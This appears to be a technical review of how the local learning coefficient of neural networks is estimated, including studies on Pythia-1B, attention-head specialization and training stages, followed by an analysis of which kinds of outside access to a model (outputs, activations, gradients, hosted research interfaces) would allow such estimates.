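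Ablation is a stronger alternative. It generally takes less compute and works on a head's outputs instead of its weights. One version replaces a head's output with its output on another text. At the end of training, this version ranked the heads in almost the same order as the refined LLC. Ablation also showed more clearly that head 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended mostly to spaces. The refined LLC was better at distinguishing the current-token head and 1:6. This comparison gives little reason to prefer the LLC for identifying which heads matter most at the end of training. The LLC's advantage was in the shapes of the curves and in what changed when the data changed.

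### Other seeds and single checkpoints

Wang and colleagues trained the same model three more times from different random starting weights, for four runs in total. Each run produced a current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head. Two of the runs had only one induction head, so the split between two induction heads on code could not occur in them. Clusters fitted to the original run sorted most heads in the other runs correctly, with some mistakes in the first layer. In one run a previous-token head fell in the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. The detailed tests of the multigram circuit come from the original run.

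The final checkpoint is enough for some of the findings, including the correlation with the number of multigrams and the different values of the two induction heads on code. Other findings require estimates from throughout training. Wang and colleagues write that they could not have clustered the heads confidently from their final values alone, and that the link between induction and code was much clearer in the curves over training. The order in which the induction heads formed and the movement of multigrams between layers are changes over time, so identifying them requires several checkpoints.

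Testing a component on many kinds of data normally takes a separate sampling run for each. For a single checkpoint, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, calculate how fast the component's average excess loss would begin to change if a little new data were mixed into the old, and call this rate a susceptibility. It equals minus the covariance, over the sampled weights, between the component's excess loss and the difference between the losses on the new and the old data. Because the weights are sampled using only the old data, the same samples can be reused for every new dataset. In a two-layer transformer of the same design, the pattern of susceptibilities over many tokens separated the induction heads from the multigram heads.

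Susceptibilities of particular components can also show a change that a whole-model measure does not show. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) followed a network as it learned to predict the motion of particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to data with many collisions switched from positive to negative at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. The same measure for the full network stayed flat throughout training.

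## Do the estimates track what a network has learned?

If λ̂ measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights, it should change when the network learns something new. Researchers have compared it with other signs of learning, and estimates for whole models tend to move with those signs. The most detailed test was on single components of a language model with a billion weights. In that test, ordinary SGLD moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed completely. When the researchers kept the samples close to the trained weights, the estimate was almost entirely a measure of curvature.

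### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed two small transformers through training. One was a two-layer language model like the one whose attention heads Wang and colleagues studied. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples. Each input listed pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the network had to predict the next y.

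They estimated the LLC of each whole network at many checkpoints and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing. The plateaus divided each run into five stages. They then searched each stage for changes in the network's behaviour or structure.

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
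| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use positions in the text |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Began to form previous-token heads |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads and made better use of earlier text |
| Language model | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned to predict roughly zero, the best guess without using the examples |
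| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Got worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalization weights fell to zero |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The researchers drew the boundaries from the LLC curve alone, so they didn't need to know in advance what the networks would learn. Runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression network, Hessian statistics did not show the boundaries clearly. However, the researchers looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, and with enough measures to choose from, someone can find one that changes in almost any interval. They call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause the changes in behaviour.

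The estimate sometimes fell. It did so while the language model was starting to form previous-token heads, and strikingly while the regression network's normalization weights were going to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the second fall came partly from those zeros, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Watanabe's free-energy formula most naturally explains rises, because a Bayesian learner with more data favors a lower loss even if λ is higher. The formula also allows λ to fall when the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of the falls an open problem.

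The rising pattern appeared clearly in a later reinforcement learning experiment by Elliott and colleagues, most of whom work at Timaeus, a research organisation behind much of the work on the LLC. They trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell and λ̂ rose, both sharply.

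### Compressibility in models of up to 6.9 billion weights

If a network's weights can change a lot without harm, the network should also tolerate crude rounding. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with many published checkpoints, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They quantized each model, which means they rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest set that kept the rise in loss below 0.5.

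Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed more values. Within each model, a straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, over a range that excluded some checkpoints.

They also derived a rough formula for the relationship. If the grid spacing is h, the cell around the trained weights has a volume of about h^d, where d is the number of weights. The cell has to fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. Taking logarithms gives

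bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

The experiment supports the direction of this formula better than its details. The formula makes λ proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the fitted lines use the number of values itself. The sizes don't match either. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates of λ in the hundreds, which they list among the serious problems with current practice. With λ = 500, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight, but any useful rounding takes at least one. Because the formula leaves out constants and assumes a small ε, this mismatch doesn't refute it, but the good fit doesn't confirm it either.

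Training time is a further complication because λ̂ and the required number of values both rise during training in most of these models. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values against the training step instead of against λ̂, the curves looked similar. Many other quantities that rise steadily during training would probably correlate with compressibility too.

Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ̂ were mostly harder to compress, but for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight generally gave the expected result, while adding noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with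 λ̂.

### A toy model with and without a transition

A smaller, informal experiment was less encouraging. It used a toy model of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. The network compresses several features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. In the textbook run, the effective rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions it uses, stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings and different random seeds followed this pattern. In runs with a clean jump, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at random moments in the same run.

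The experimenter then varied the sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represents only two features and makes no such transition, yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much during training as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The timing was also unexpected, because the measurable change in λ̂ came with the jump in rank, long after features emerged at around step 700.

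The comparison between sparsities is partly confounded, because features are present more than twice as often at 0.3 as at 0.7, which makes the loss steeper and can raise λ̂ at fixed settings. Also, a network that learns two features is still learning, so there was no reason to expect a constant λ. But the result means that a rise in λ̂ alone doesn't show that a particular structure has formed.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

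To check λ̂ against the inner workings of a large model, researchers need a mechanism identified without using λ̂. Ji and colleagues chose bracket matching. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. A simple algorithm solves this task by putting each opening bracket on top of a stack, removing it when the matching closing bracket appears, and using the bracket on top to determine the next closing bracket. Every intermediate quantity in the algorithm therefore has a known value at every position.

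Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 143,000. With four types of bracket, the final model's top prediction was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its wrong predictions were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that position. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

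Ji and colleagues found the circuit by setting each component's output to zero (zero-ablation), and then restoring components to an ablated model until it recovered 80 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. The first layer encodes the tokens, and components in the next five layers update the stack. Five later heads read which type of bracket is needed, an MLP block in the twelfth layer converts this into a closing bracket, and the last three MLP blocks shape the prediction.

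They confirmed these roles on new strings. When they removed the 24 dimensions that represent the stack from the outputs of the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing 24 random dimensions left it at about 60 per cent.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues first ran ordinary SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, then measured how far the weights had moved. For one head, each of the 160 steps added noise with a variance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The noise alone therefore moved each weight by about √(160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.063, while a typical weight has a size of about 0.024. In 24 direct measurements, covering five components and the whole model, each at four checkpoints, the weights moved by a median of 4.8 times the size of a typical weight.

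A change of that size erases most of what the network learned. When the chain moved all the weights of the final model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 expected from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens.

These first settings pulled the weights unusually weakly towards their trained values, with γ at 0.1 or less. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the 24 cases with settings from the reference software for LLC estimation, including γ = 100 and nβ = 636. The weights still moved by three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size, and no chain ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. At the smaller step size, most of the estimates were negative, because the gradient trained the model on the bracket strings and the loss fell below its starting value.

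The negative estimates depend partly on the choice of data, since a chain run on general text, like Pythia-1B's training data, would have less room to lower the loss. The large movements come from the noise and would occur with any data.

A stronger pull would keep the weights close, but holding each one within about 5 per cent of its typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. The threshold γ/(nβ) would then be about 1,100, and directions with curvature well below it contribute little to the estimate. In almost every direction, the loss would no longer influence the samples, which would come only from the Gaussian pull that Ji and colleagues call the prior.

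The difficulty comes from the number of nearly flat directions. A head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million weights, and close to their trained values the loss restricts movement in relatively few directions. In the rest, only the pull toward the trained weights limits movement. But a direction that is flat for small changes may not stay flat when two million weights each move by several times their size.

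### Keeping the samples close

Ji and colleagues replaced the chain with independent random draws. For each component, they drew 128 displacements from a Gaussian and applied each one in both directions, giving 256 displacements. They measured each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, so a spread of 0.1 moves the weights by about 10 per cent of that size.

A draw counted only if it met these conditions:

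- The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model's predictions was at most 0.02.
- The loss changed by at most 0.1 and the accuracy by at most two percentage points.
- No matrix moved by more than half its typical size.

The limits on predictions, loss and accuracy applied both at the closing brackets and at all positions. Each draw also had to meet the conditions at half and a quarter of its full displacement. At a spread of 0.025, all 256 draws passed for 99.96 per cent of the pairs of component and checkpoint tested. This fell to 88.5 per cent at a spread of 0.1 and 18 per cent at 0.4.

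The draws come from the Gaussian pull, while the estimator needs an average over the localized tempered posterior. Ji and colleagues corrected for the difference by weighting each draw by exp(−nβ·K), where K is that draw's Kullback–Leibler divergence. This works when nβ is small, but when nβ is large, a few draws receive nearly all the weight and the average becomes unreliable.

For larger values of nβ, Ji and colleagues used the quadratic formula, which needs only the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher information. This matrix has 2.1 million rows for a single head, too many to store, but a program can multiply it by a vector without writing it out. They estimated the spread of eigenvalues for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by the matrix. They also checked the formula on a sample of these by drawing weights from the matching Gaussian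 and computing their actual divergence.

The quadratic formula was very accurate. At nβ/γ = 10,000, the highest ratio checked in this way, the non-quadratic part of the loss changed the median estimate by only 0.03 per cent. That part was larger at greater distances, reaching almost 10 per cent of the estimate at a spread of 0.4.

Some of this agreement arises because the sampled weights stay close to the trained ones, and most smooth functions are nearly quadratic over small enough changes. The exceptions are directions in which the loss has zero curvature but still rises, as w⁴ does at w = 0. Ji and colleagues found no sign that such directions contribute much to the estimate at these settings. Very weak ones might affect it only at a much higher nβ.

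Their estimates also never converged. Increasing nβ/γ from 10,000 to a million multiplied the estimate by about 16, and it grew even faster beyond that. No gap separates the curvatures of constrained directions from those of free ones, so a higher nβ always brings more directions into the count, and no practical setting gives the true λ of a component.

### Does curvature follow a component's role?

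When nβ/γ is small, λ̂ is proportional to the Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures in the Fisher information. Ji and colleagues compared this trace with the effect of zero-ablating a component, measured as the divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. They computed both on the same bracket strings.

For each component, they calculated how closely the two quantities moved together from one checkpoint to the next. They used a partial rank correlation, which compares the order of the values after removing what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step can explain. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97 per cent of the components had a positive correlation. The median was only slightly higher for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49). When they compared the values themselves instead of the changes, the median was 0.15.

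Most of the 0.51 correlation comes from a trend shared across the model's components. Pairing a component's Fisher trace with the typical ablation curve of all the components, instead of its own curve, gave a correlation of 0.50. Pairing it with the curve of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. For 82 per cent of components, the trace correlated more strongly with the component's own curve than with most of the others, so it carries a little information about individual components.

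A component's Fisher trace can also change because weights elsewhere in the network change. Ji and colleagues showed this by building hybrid models that took the component's own weights, the layers before it and the layers after it from either of two checkpoints, in every combination. The later layers accounted for 44 per cent of the change in the trace, the earlier layers for 35 per cent and the component's own weights for 21 per cent. Late in training the traces rose, although the changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered them. The LLC curve of a single attention head could likewise reflect changes elsewhere in the network.

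At high nβ, λ̂ is closer to a count of constrained directions, which is what λ is meant to measure. This count was more specific to each component than the trace was. Its changes had a median correlation with changes in ablation effect of 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. Ji and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that once a circuit's components are in place, their effects get stronger along directions the data already constrain, so the number of constrained directions hardly changes.

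A one-weight example also shows that the LLC does not measure a component's importance. Suppose a model's output is s·θ plus noise of variance 1, with a trained value of θ = 1. The divergence is ½·s²·(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for any s above zero. Setting θ to zero raises the divergence from 0 to s²/2, which can be any positive number depending on s. A low correlation with ablation therefore does not by itself mean that λ̂ is wrong.

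Backup components complicate the comparison further. At step 32,000, ablating all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to 0.08. Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in the joint effect (0.03). Ji and colleagues also measured how pairs of components interact, using a kind of curvature that appears only when both outputs change. Its median correlations with the interactions between the pairs' ablations were weak, at 0.14 to 0.16 for circuit pairs and about 0.05 for control pairs.

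A simpler measurement worked better for single components. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output up and down by a fraction of a per cent and measured the curvature of the resulting divergence. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of zero-ablation, and once they accounted for the curvature, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. This agreement is unsurprising because ablation scales the same output to zero.

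### The final model, on two kinds of text

Ji and colleagues also tested whether ranking the finished model's components by λ̂ gives the same order as ranking them by ablation. They used a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move, with nβ = 1,000 and a spread of 0.1. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the bracket strings. On natural text containing brackets it was 0.16, and slightly negative among the attention heads alone.

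As they point out, they had not identified the circuit on natural text, but this does not explain the drop, because the comparison needs only λ̂ and the ablation effects, both measured on the same text. Zero-ablation was not too drastic either, since reducing the outputs by 1 per cent gave almost the same correlation. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one.

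The units used for the weights made a large difference. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement with noise of the same absolute size for every weight, instead of noise proportional to the typical weight in each matrix.

| Text | Noise relative to each matrix | Same noise for every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bracket strings | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Natural text with brackets | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The true λ would be the same in either set of units. The estimates differ because at these settings they depend on the sizes of the curvatures. Ranking the components by λ̂ gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997 on the bracket strings. All these results come from one model and one task. A researcher using λ̂ to find important components in another model would have no obvious way to choose the units beforehand.

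### Estimates that are useful without being local

The first SGLD runs on Pythia-1B moved the weights a long way, but their estimates still contained a signal. Ji and colleagues compared them with the accuracy of a probe, a linear formula that predicts the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket from the network's internal activations. The network learns to represent this distance during training. Over training, the SGLD estimates followed the probe's accuracy with a median correlation of 0.75, or 0.46 after allowing for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. None of the local measures followed it nearly as closely. But the changes between neighbouring checkpoints were almost uncorrelated, so the evidence shows only that two slowly changing curves have a similar shape.

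Part of the signal is simply the checkpoint's loss. If the noise ruins the network, the sampled loss reaches much the same high value whichever checkpoint the chain started from. The estimate is then nβ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's loss, so plotting it gives the loss curve upside down. For Pythia-1B as a whole, the correlation between λ̂ and the negative of the loss was 0.99. This explanation is incomplete, because it fits much less well after step 2,000, and the estimates for single components still followed the probe after Ji and colleagues had allowed for the loss.

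The Pythia estimates of Urdshals and colleagues do not appear to be local either. Ji and colleagues did not test the settings used for them, which include an adaptive sampler and γ = 300, so the evidence here comes from the estimator's formula. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the average sampled loss was 100/30, or 3.3, above the trained model's loss. On a geometric average, the sampled models therefore gave the correct next token about 1/27 of the probability that the trained model gave it. Estimates of several hundred imply a still larger rise in loss.

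This suggests another explanation for why λ̂ tracked compressibility. Rounding the weights until the loss rises by 0.5 also tests how robust a network is to substantial changes in all its weights at once. Both procedures could be measuring this robustness, in which case the correlation would be real and useful even though neither result would provide much information about λ.

In the small transformers, λ̂ does not simply mirror the loss curve. While the regression network's normalization weights were going to zero, λ̂ fell even though the network was still improving on typical inputs. If λ̂ only mirrored the loss, it would have risen. It must also have reflected some other change, which could be the extra degeneracy that Hoogland and colleagues propose or a change in how the network responds to larger movements of its weights.

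## Why are outputs and activations not enough?

Every estimate described so far came from a network whose weights the researchers could change. Someone using a closed model over the internet can usually only send it text and read its outputs. A developer might also let them read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output. In general, neither kind of access is enough to find the LLC.

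### What one sampling step uses

Each step of SGLD reads the current weights, computes and saves their loss on a batch of data, then overwrites the weights using the gradient of that loss and fresh noise. For one attention head of Pythia-1B, the weights, the gradient and the noise are each a list of 2.1 million numbers. The loss is a single number, and the estimate uses only the losses saved across steps.

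The person running the sampler doesn't need to see the trained weights. Ji and colleagues write the SGLD step in terms of the displacement u = w − w*:

Δu = −(ε/2)·[nβ·∇L_B(w* + u) + γ·u] + η

Here the trained weights w* appear only inside the loss. Someone who knows only u can therefore run the sampler, as long as another program adds u to w* and returns the loss and its gradient.

The gradient only makes the sampling efficient. Lau and colleagues note that their estimator's definition allows many sampling methods. They chose SGLD because traditional samplers compute gradients over the entire dataset, which takes too much computation for modern networks. Two of the methods Ji and colleagues used on Pythia-1B need no gradients.

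The first is a Metropolis sampler, which proposes a random move and then decides whether to accept it. From a displacement u, it proposes

u′ = √(1 − a²)·u + a·ξ/√γ

where ξ is a list of standard Gaussian random numbers and a, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. If K(u) is the rise in loss at u, the sampler accepts the move with probability

min(1, exp(−nβ·(K(u′) − K(u))))

If the sampler rejects the move, it stays at u and counts the old loss again. The proposal formula already accounts for the pull towards w*, so the decision depends only on the loss at u and the loss at the proposed point. Each run in the final-checkpoint comparison took about 3,000 loss evaluations per component, each over the same 128 strings. Ji and colleagues could later reconstruct the sampled weights from the random-number seed and the record of accepted moves.

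The second method, importance weighting, reweights draws from the Gaussian pull. It becomes impractical when the data constrain many directions. If a direction's curvature μ satisfies nβ·μ = 99γ, it contributes 0.495 to λ̂, and the weights are so unequal that 100 draws are equivalent to about 14 equally weighted ones. With ten such directions, a billion draws are equivalent to about three.

The Metropolis sampler works better because it can take smaller steps, but it then needs more of them. In idealized cases, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of constrained directions, whereas for a Metropolis sampler guided by gradients it grows as the cube root of that number. The Pythia-1B runs avoided most of this difficulty because they used nβ/γ = 10, at which the data barely restrict the samples, so they do not show that losses alone would be practical at settings where the data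 restrict the samples more.

One could also reconstruct the gradient from losses by changing one weight at a time. For a single head, this takes 2.1 million extra loss evaluations per step, while backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few loss evaluations.

Sampling therefore requires at least the loss at weights displaced by amounts that the sampler chooses. Access to the gradient at those weights also makes SGLD possible.

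### The argument from equal outputs

Querying an unchanged model, however extensively, cannot replace this access in every case. For example, a network might have two 2×2 linear layers, y = ABx, and a correct output that is always zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, the average squared error is the sum of the squared entries of AB.

At one setting of the weights, A and B are both zero, and λ = 3/2 by the earlier dimension count. At another, A is zero and B is the identity matrix. B stays invertible under small changes, so we can describe the weights near this second setting by B and the product C = AB instead of by B and A, and recover A as C·B⁻¹. This change of coordinates is smooth in both directions, so λ stays the same. In the new coordinates, the loss is the sum of the squares of the four entries of C and doesn't depend on B, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

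Both networks output zero for every input. An outsider who knows the architecture, the data and the loss function can query the networks as often as they like and will get the same answers from both. Any method that uses only those answers must therefore give the same result for both networks (or the same distribution of results, if it uses random numbers), so it can't be right for both. The best single guess, 1.75, is off by 0.25 for each network.

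We can tell the two networks apart by changing their weights slightly. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all eight weights, the average loss rises to 0.0008 in the first network and 0.0408 in the second.

The problem doesn't depend on training ending exactly at zero, which is unlikely. Suppose A and B are both 0.001 times the identity in one network, while in a second network A is 0.000001 times the identity and B is the identity. Both networks multiply their input by one millionth. If that is the correct output, λ = 2 for both because all the matrices are invertible. Yet the same noise again raises the loss to about 0.0008 in the first network and 0.0408 in the second. At practical settings the estimates would differ too, so outputs can fail to determine λ̂ even when they determine λ.

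Transformers contain pairs of matrices like these. Two matrices determine what an attention head copies, with only a weighted sum over positions between them, so the head's output depends on them only through their product.

The argument rules out a method that works for every network, but outputs may be enough for some. Lau and colleagues cite research on when a network's function determines its weights, apart from changes that don't affect the function, such as reordering the units. In those cases, someone with unlimited, exact outputs could in principle reconstruct an equivalent set of weights and find λ from them. But Lau and colleagues also describe the LLC as a measure of how identifiable a network is near particular weights. Reconstruction is hardest in degenerate networks, where λ differs most from a parameter count.

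Models with the same outputs can have very different values of λ. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two ways of adding numbers modulo p, where the answer wraps round after p − 1. A lookup table stores separate output probabilities for each of the p² pairs of inputs, with p − 1 free numbers per pair. A shared rule uses the same p − 1 numbers for every pair. For p = 11, λ is 605 for the table and 5 for the rule, although both give exactly the same probabilities.

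These two models have different adjustable numbers, while the two matrix networks have the same architecture, so this comparison supports a slightly different point, that λ depends on which changes to a model we allow. Lžičař counted the independent ways a trained network's predictions could change and found 1,210 when all its weights could move, but 10 when only changes that preserved the shared rule were allowed. For p = 5 and p = 7, untrained networks had the same counts as trained ones, so the counts don't measure what the network learned in training.

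In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) make the same point about computer programs. They study a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, that can misread each entry of its program with some probability. These probabilities serve as the weights. Two programs can give the same answers when the machine reads them correctly but have different geometry because they respond differently to misreadings. For example, if a program corrects errors as it runs, many of the low-order terms of the loss vanish, which puts an upper limit on λ, but running the program without misreadings would not reveal this.

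### What activations add

Reading the activations would distinguish the first pair of matrix networks, because the value passed from B to A is zero in one and x in the other. But even a complete recording of activations cannot always distinguish networks with different λ. Suppose B is zero in both networks, and A is zero in one and the identity in the other. All the activations after the input are then zero in both, whatever the input, but λ is 3/2 when A is zero and 2 when A is the identity.

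The recording fails here because A never receives a nonzero input. When a layer's inputs vary enough, its recorded inputs and outputs reveal its weights. Suppose a layer computes y = Wh. Put the recorded inputs in the columns of a matrix H and the outputs in the columns of Y. If the inputs span every dimension, least squares gives

W = Y·Hᵀ·(H·Hᵀ)⁻¹

The first matrix in each MLP block of Pythia-1B takes 2,048 inputs and has about 16.8 million weights. In exact arithmetic, recordings of the layer's inputs and outputs at 2,049 suitable positions in a text would determine all the weights and biases. Rounding errors and inputs that resemble each other would increase the number of positions needed, but a modest amount of text might still be enough.

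This requires recording both the inputs and the outputs of a single matrix. If an interface shows only what enters and leaves a whole attention head, the outsider can at best learn the product of its last two matrices. The equal-outputs argument then applies to the head, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

An outsider who can also overwrite activations can learn much more. In the two networks that recordings could not distinguish, the outsider could replace the zeros entering A with other vectors and work out A from the outputs.

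More generally, an outsider can reproduce a change to a component's weights by changing its output, which is called patching. Ji and colleagues state this as an identity. If a displacement u of a component's weights changes its output by Δo(x; u) on the input x, then

predictions with the weights displaced by u = predictions of the unchanged model with Δo(x; u) added to the component's output

Every later part of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it computes the same result. This holds only if the patch covers every position in the text and every place where the network uses the component, and if the component's weights affect the rest of the network only through its output.

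Ji and colleagues checked the identity on sampled weights for two components of Pythia-1B. For an MLP block, patching exactly reproduced every log-probability they scored. For an attention head, the largest difference was 0.00002, which they attribute to the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

The patch for a whole head or MLP block is the difference between the component's outputs with the displaced weights and with the trained ones, so calculating it requires the component's weights. Without those weights, the outsider can't calculate the patch from the identity alone.

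For a single matrix, however, the weights cancel. If we change W by U, the output changes by

(W + U)·h − W·h = U·h

so one needs only the input h and the chosen displacement U. Suppose an outsider can read the input to every matrix in the network and overwrite its output. By working through the layers in order, they can imitate a change to all the matrices at once without knowing any of them. They can then compute the loss at any displacement of those matrices, which is all the Metropolis sampler needs. Complete access to activations therefore amounts to weight access.

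Ordinary activation experiments don't measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Patching activations imitates a weight change only if the patches on all inputs come from the same change, and replacing an output with zero or an average generally doesn't meet this condition. Ji and colleagues give the example of a component that has one adjustable weight and adds the same value at a given position for every text. Replacing its output with the average at that position changes nothing, so the component appears to have no effect. But the loss rises as the square of any change to its weight, so its local learning coefficient, λ, is 1/2.

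### Gradients at the trained weights

A developer might instead keep the weights fixed and share gradients. The gradient of the average loss is zero at a minimum, so it doesn't help there. Gradients of the individual predictions determine the Fisher information and therefore the quadratic part of the loss. An outsider can then use the Fisher eigenvalues to calculate λ̂ from the quadratic formula for any nβ and γ, without sampling.

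This is only as accurate as the quadratic approximation. Suppose a model has one weight w, its output is w² plus noise of variance 1, and its trained weight is 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model is ½·w⁴, so λ = 1/4. The output's derivative, 2w, is zero at the trained weight, so the Fisher information is also zero. In a second model, w has no effect on the output and λ = 0. Both models have the same outputs and gradients at w = 0, so we cannot determine λ from these alone.

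The matrix networks have the same problem. When A and B are both zero, changing either one alone leaves AB at zero, so every first derivative of the output is zero and we can't tell from the gradients that λ is 3/2. When A is zero and B is the identity, we can find four constrained directions from the gradients, which gives the correct value of 2.

Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the number of independent directions in which the predictions change to first order, provided that number is constant throughout a neighbourhood of w*. In the model with output w², the number is zero at w = 0 and one everywhere else, so the condition fails at w = 0. Checking the condition for a particular network therefore also requires information about nearby weights, such as gradients at those weights or a proof based on the architecture.

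Higher derivatives of the loss at the trained weights would in principle supply the missing information, since they determine the shape of an analytic loss near those weights. But a head with 2.1 million weights has about 8 × 10²³ different fourth derivatives, so it is far easier to evaluate the loss at nearby weights.

The omission may be small in practice, as it was in Pythia-1B near the trained weights. But Ji and colleagues found this by changing the weights and measuring what the quadratic part left out.

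### One estimate or a curve

A single estimate needs only one set of trained weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* follows λ̂ through training, which requires the weights from many moments of training. If the developer has not kept those checkpoints, researchers cannot do this with access to the final model alone.

Storing many checkpoints is practical for a small model. At two bytes per weight, 154 checkpoints of a billion-weight model take up about 300 gigabytes. The same number of checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take up about 300 terabytes.

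The checkpoints also have to share one scale for the displacements. Ji and colleagues used the typical size of each matrix's weights at the end of training for every checkpoint. When they instead used the typical size at each checkpoint, the checkpoints ranked considerably differently by Fisher trace, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 between the two curves for the seven components they tested both ways. An outsider who wants to compare checkpoints therefore needs either these typical sizes or a server that applies the same scale every time.

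### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What it allows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs only | Tests of behaviour | The loss and its response to changed weights |
| Output probabilities | The loss at the trained weights | How the loss changes when the weights move |
| Recorded activations | Recovery of a matrix whose inputs span every dimension | Weights that the recorded inputs do not reveal |
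| Reading and overwriting a whole component's output | Ablation and patching | The component's weights, needed to imitate a change to them |
| Reading the input and overwriting the output of every matrix | The loss at any displacement of the matrices | Nothing essential for sampling them |
| Gradients of predictions at the trained weights | The Fisher information and the quadratic part of λ̂ | Directions in which the loss rises as w⁴ |
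| Loss at chosen displacements of the weights | Metropolis sampling and importance weighting | Efficient sampling when the data constrain many directions |
| Loss and gradient at chosen displacements | SGLD | Earlier moments of training |
| The same, at stored checkpoints | Curves of λ̂ over training | Moments between checkpoints |

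## Which existing research interfaces come close to allowing it?

As of December 2026, no major developer of closed models publicly offers a way to measure the loss at chosen weights, the minimum the estimator needs. Two services for open-weight models (models with published weights) come closer. Tinker trains small additions to a hosted model, and mainly lacks the random noise that SGLD adds at each step. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs researchers' code inside a hosted model, which can imitate a change to the weights.

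### Text and token probabilities

Most companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's reply. Some APIs also return log-probabilities. For example, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets a customer request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position of the reply, with their log-probabilities.

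These numbers cover only the tokens that the model writes, but a customer could still work out the loss on their own text one token at a time. For each token, they would send the text that precedes it, request one more token, and look up the log-probability of the token that actually came next. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 requests. If the right token is not among the top 20, the customer learns only that its probability is at most 1/21. The model also receives the text as a chat message, which can change its predictions. This procedure gives only the baseline loss at w*.

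Log-probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models no longer returned them, the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). According to an error message quoted by a customer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI does not let customers switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, so Astra probably doesn't return log-probabilities.

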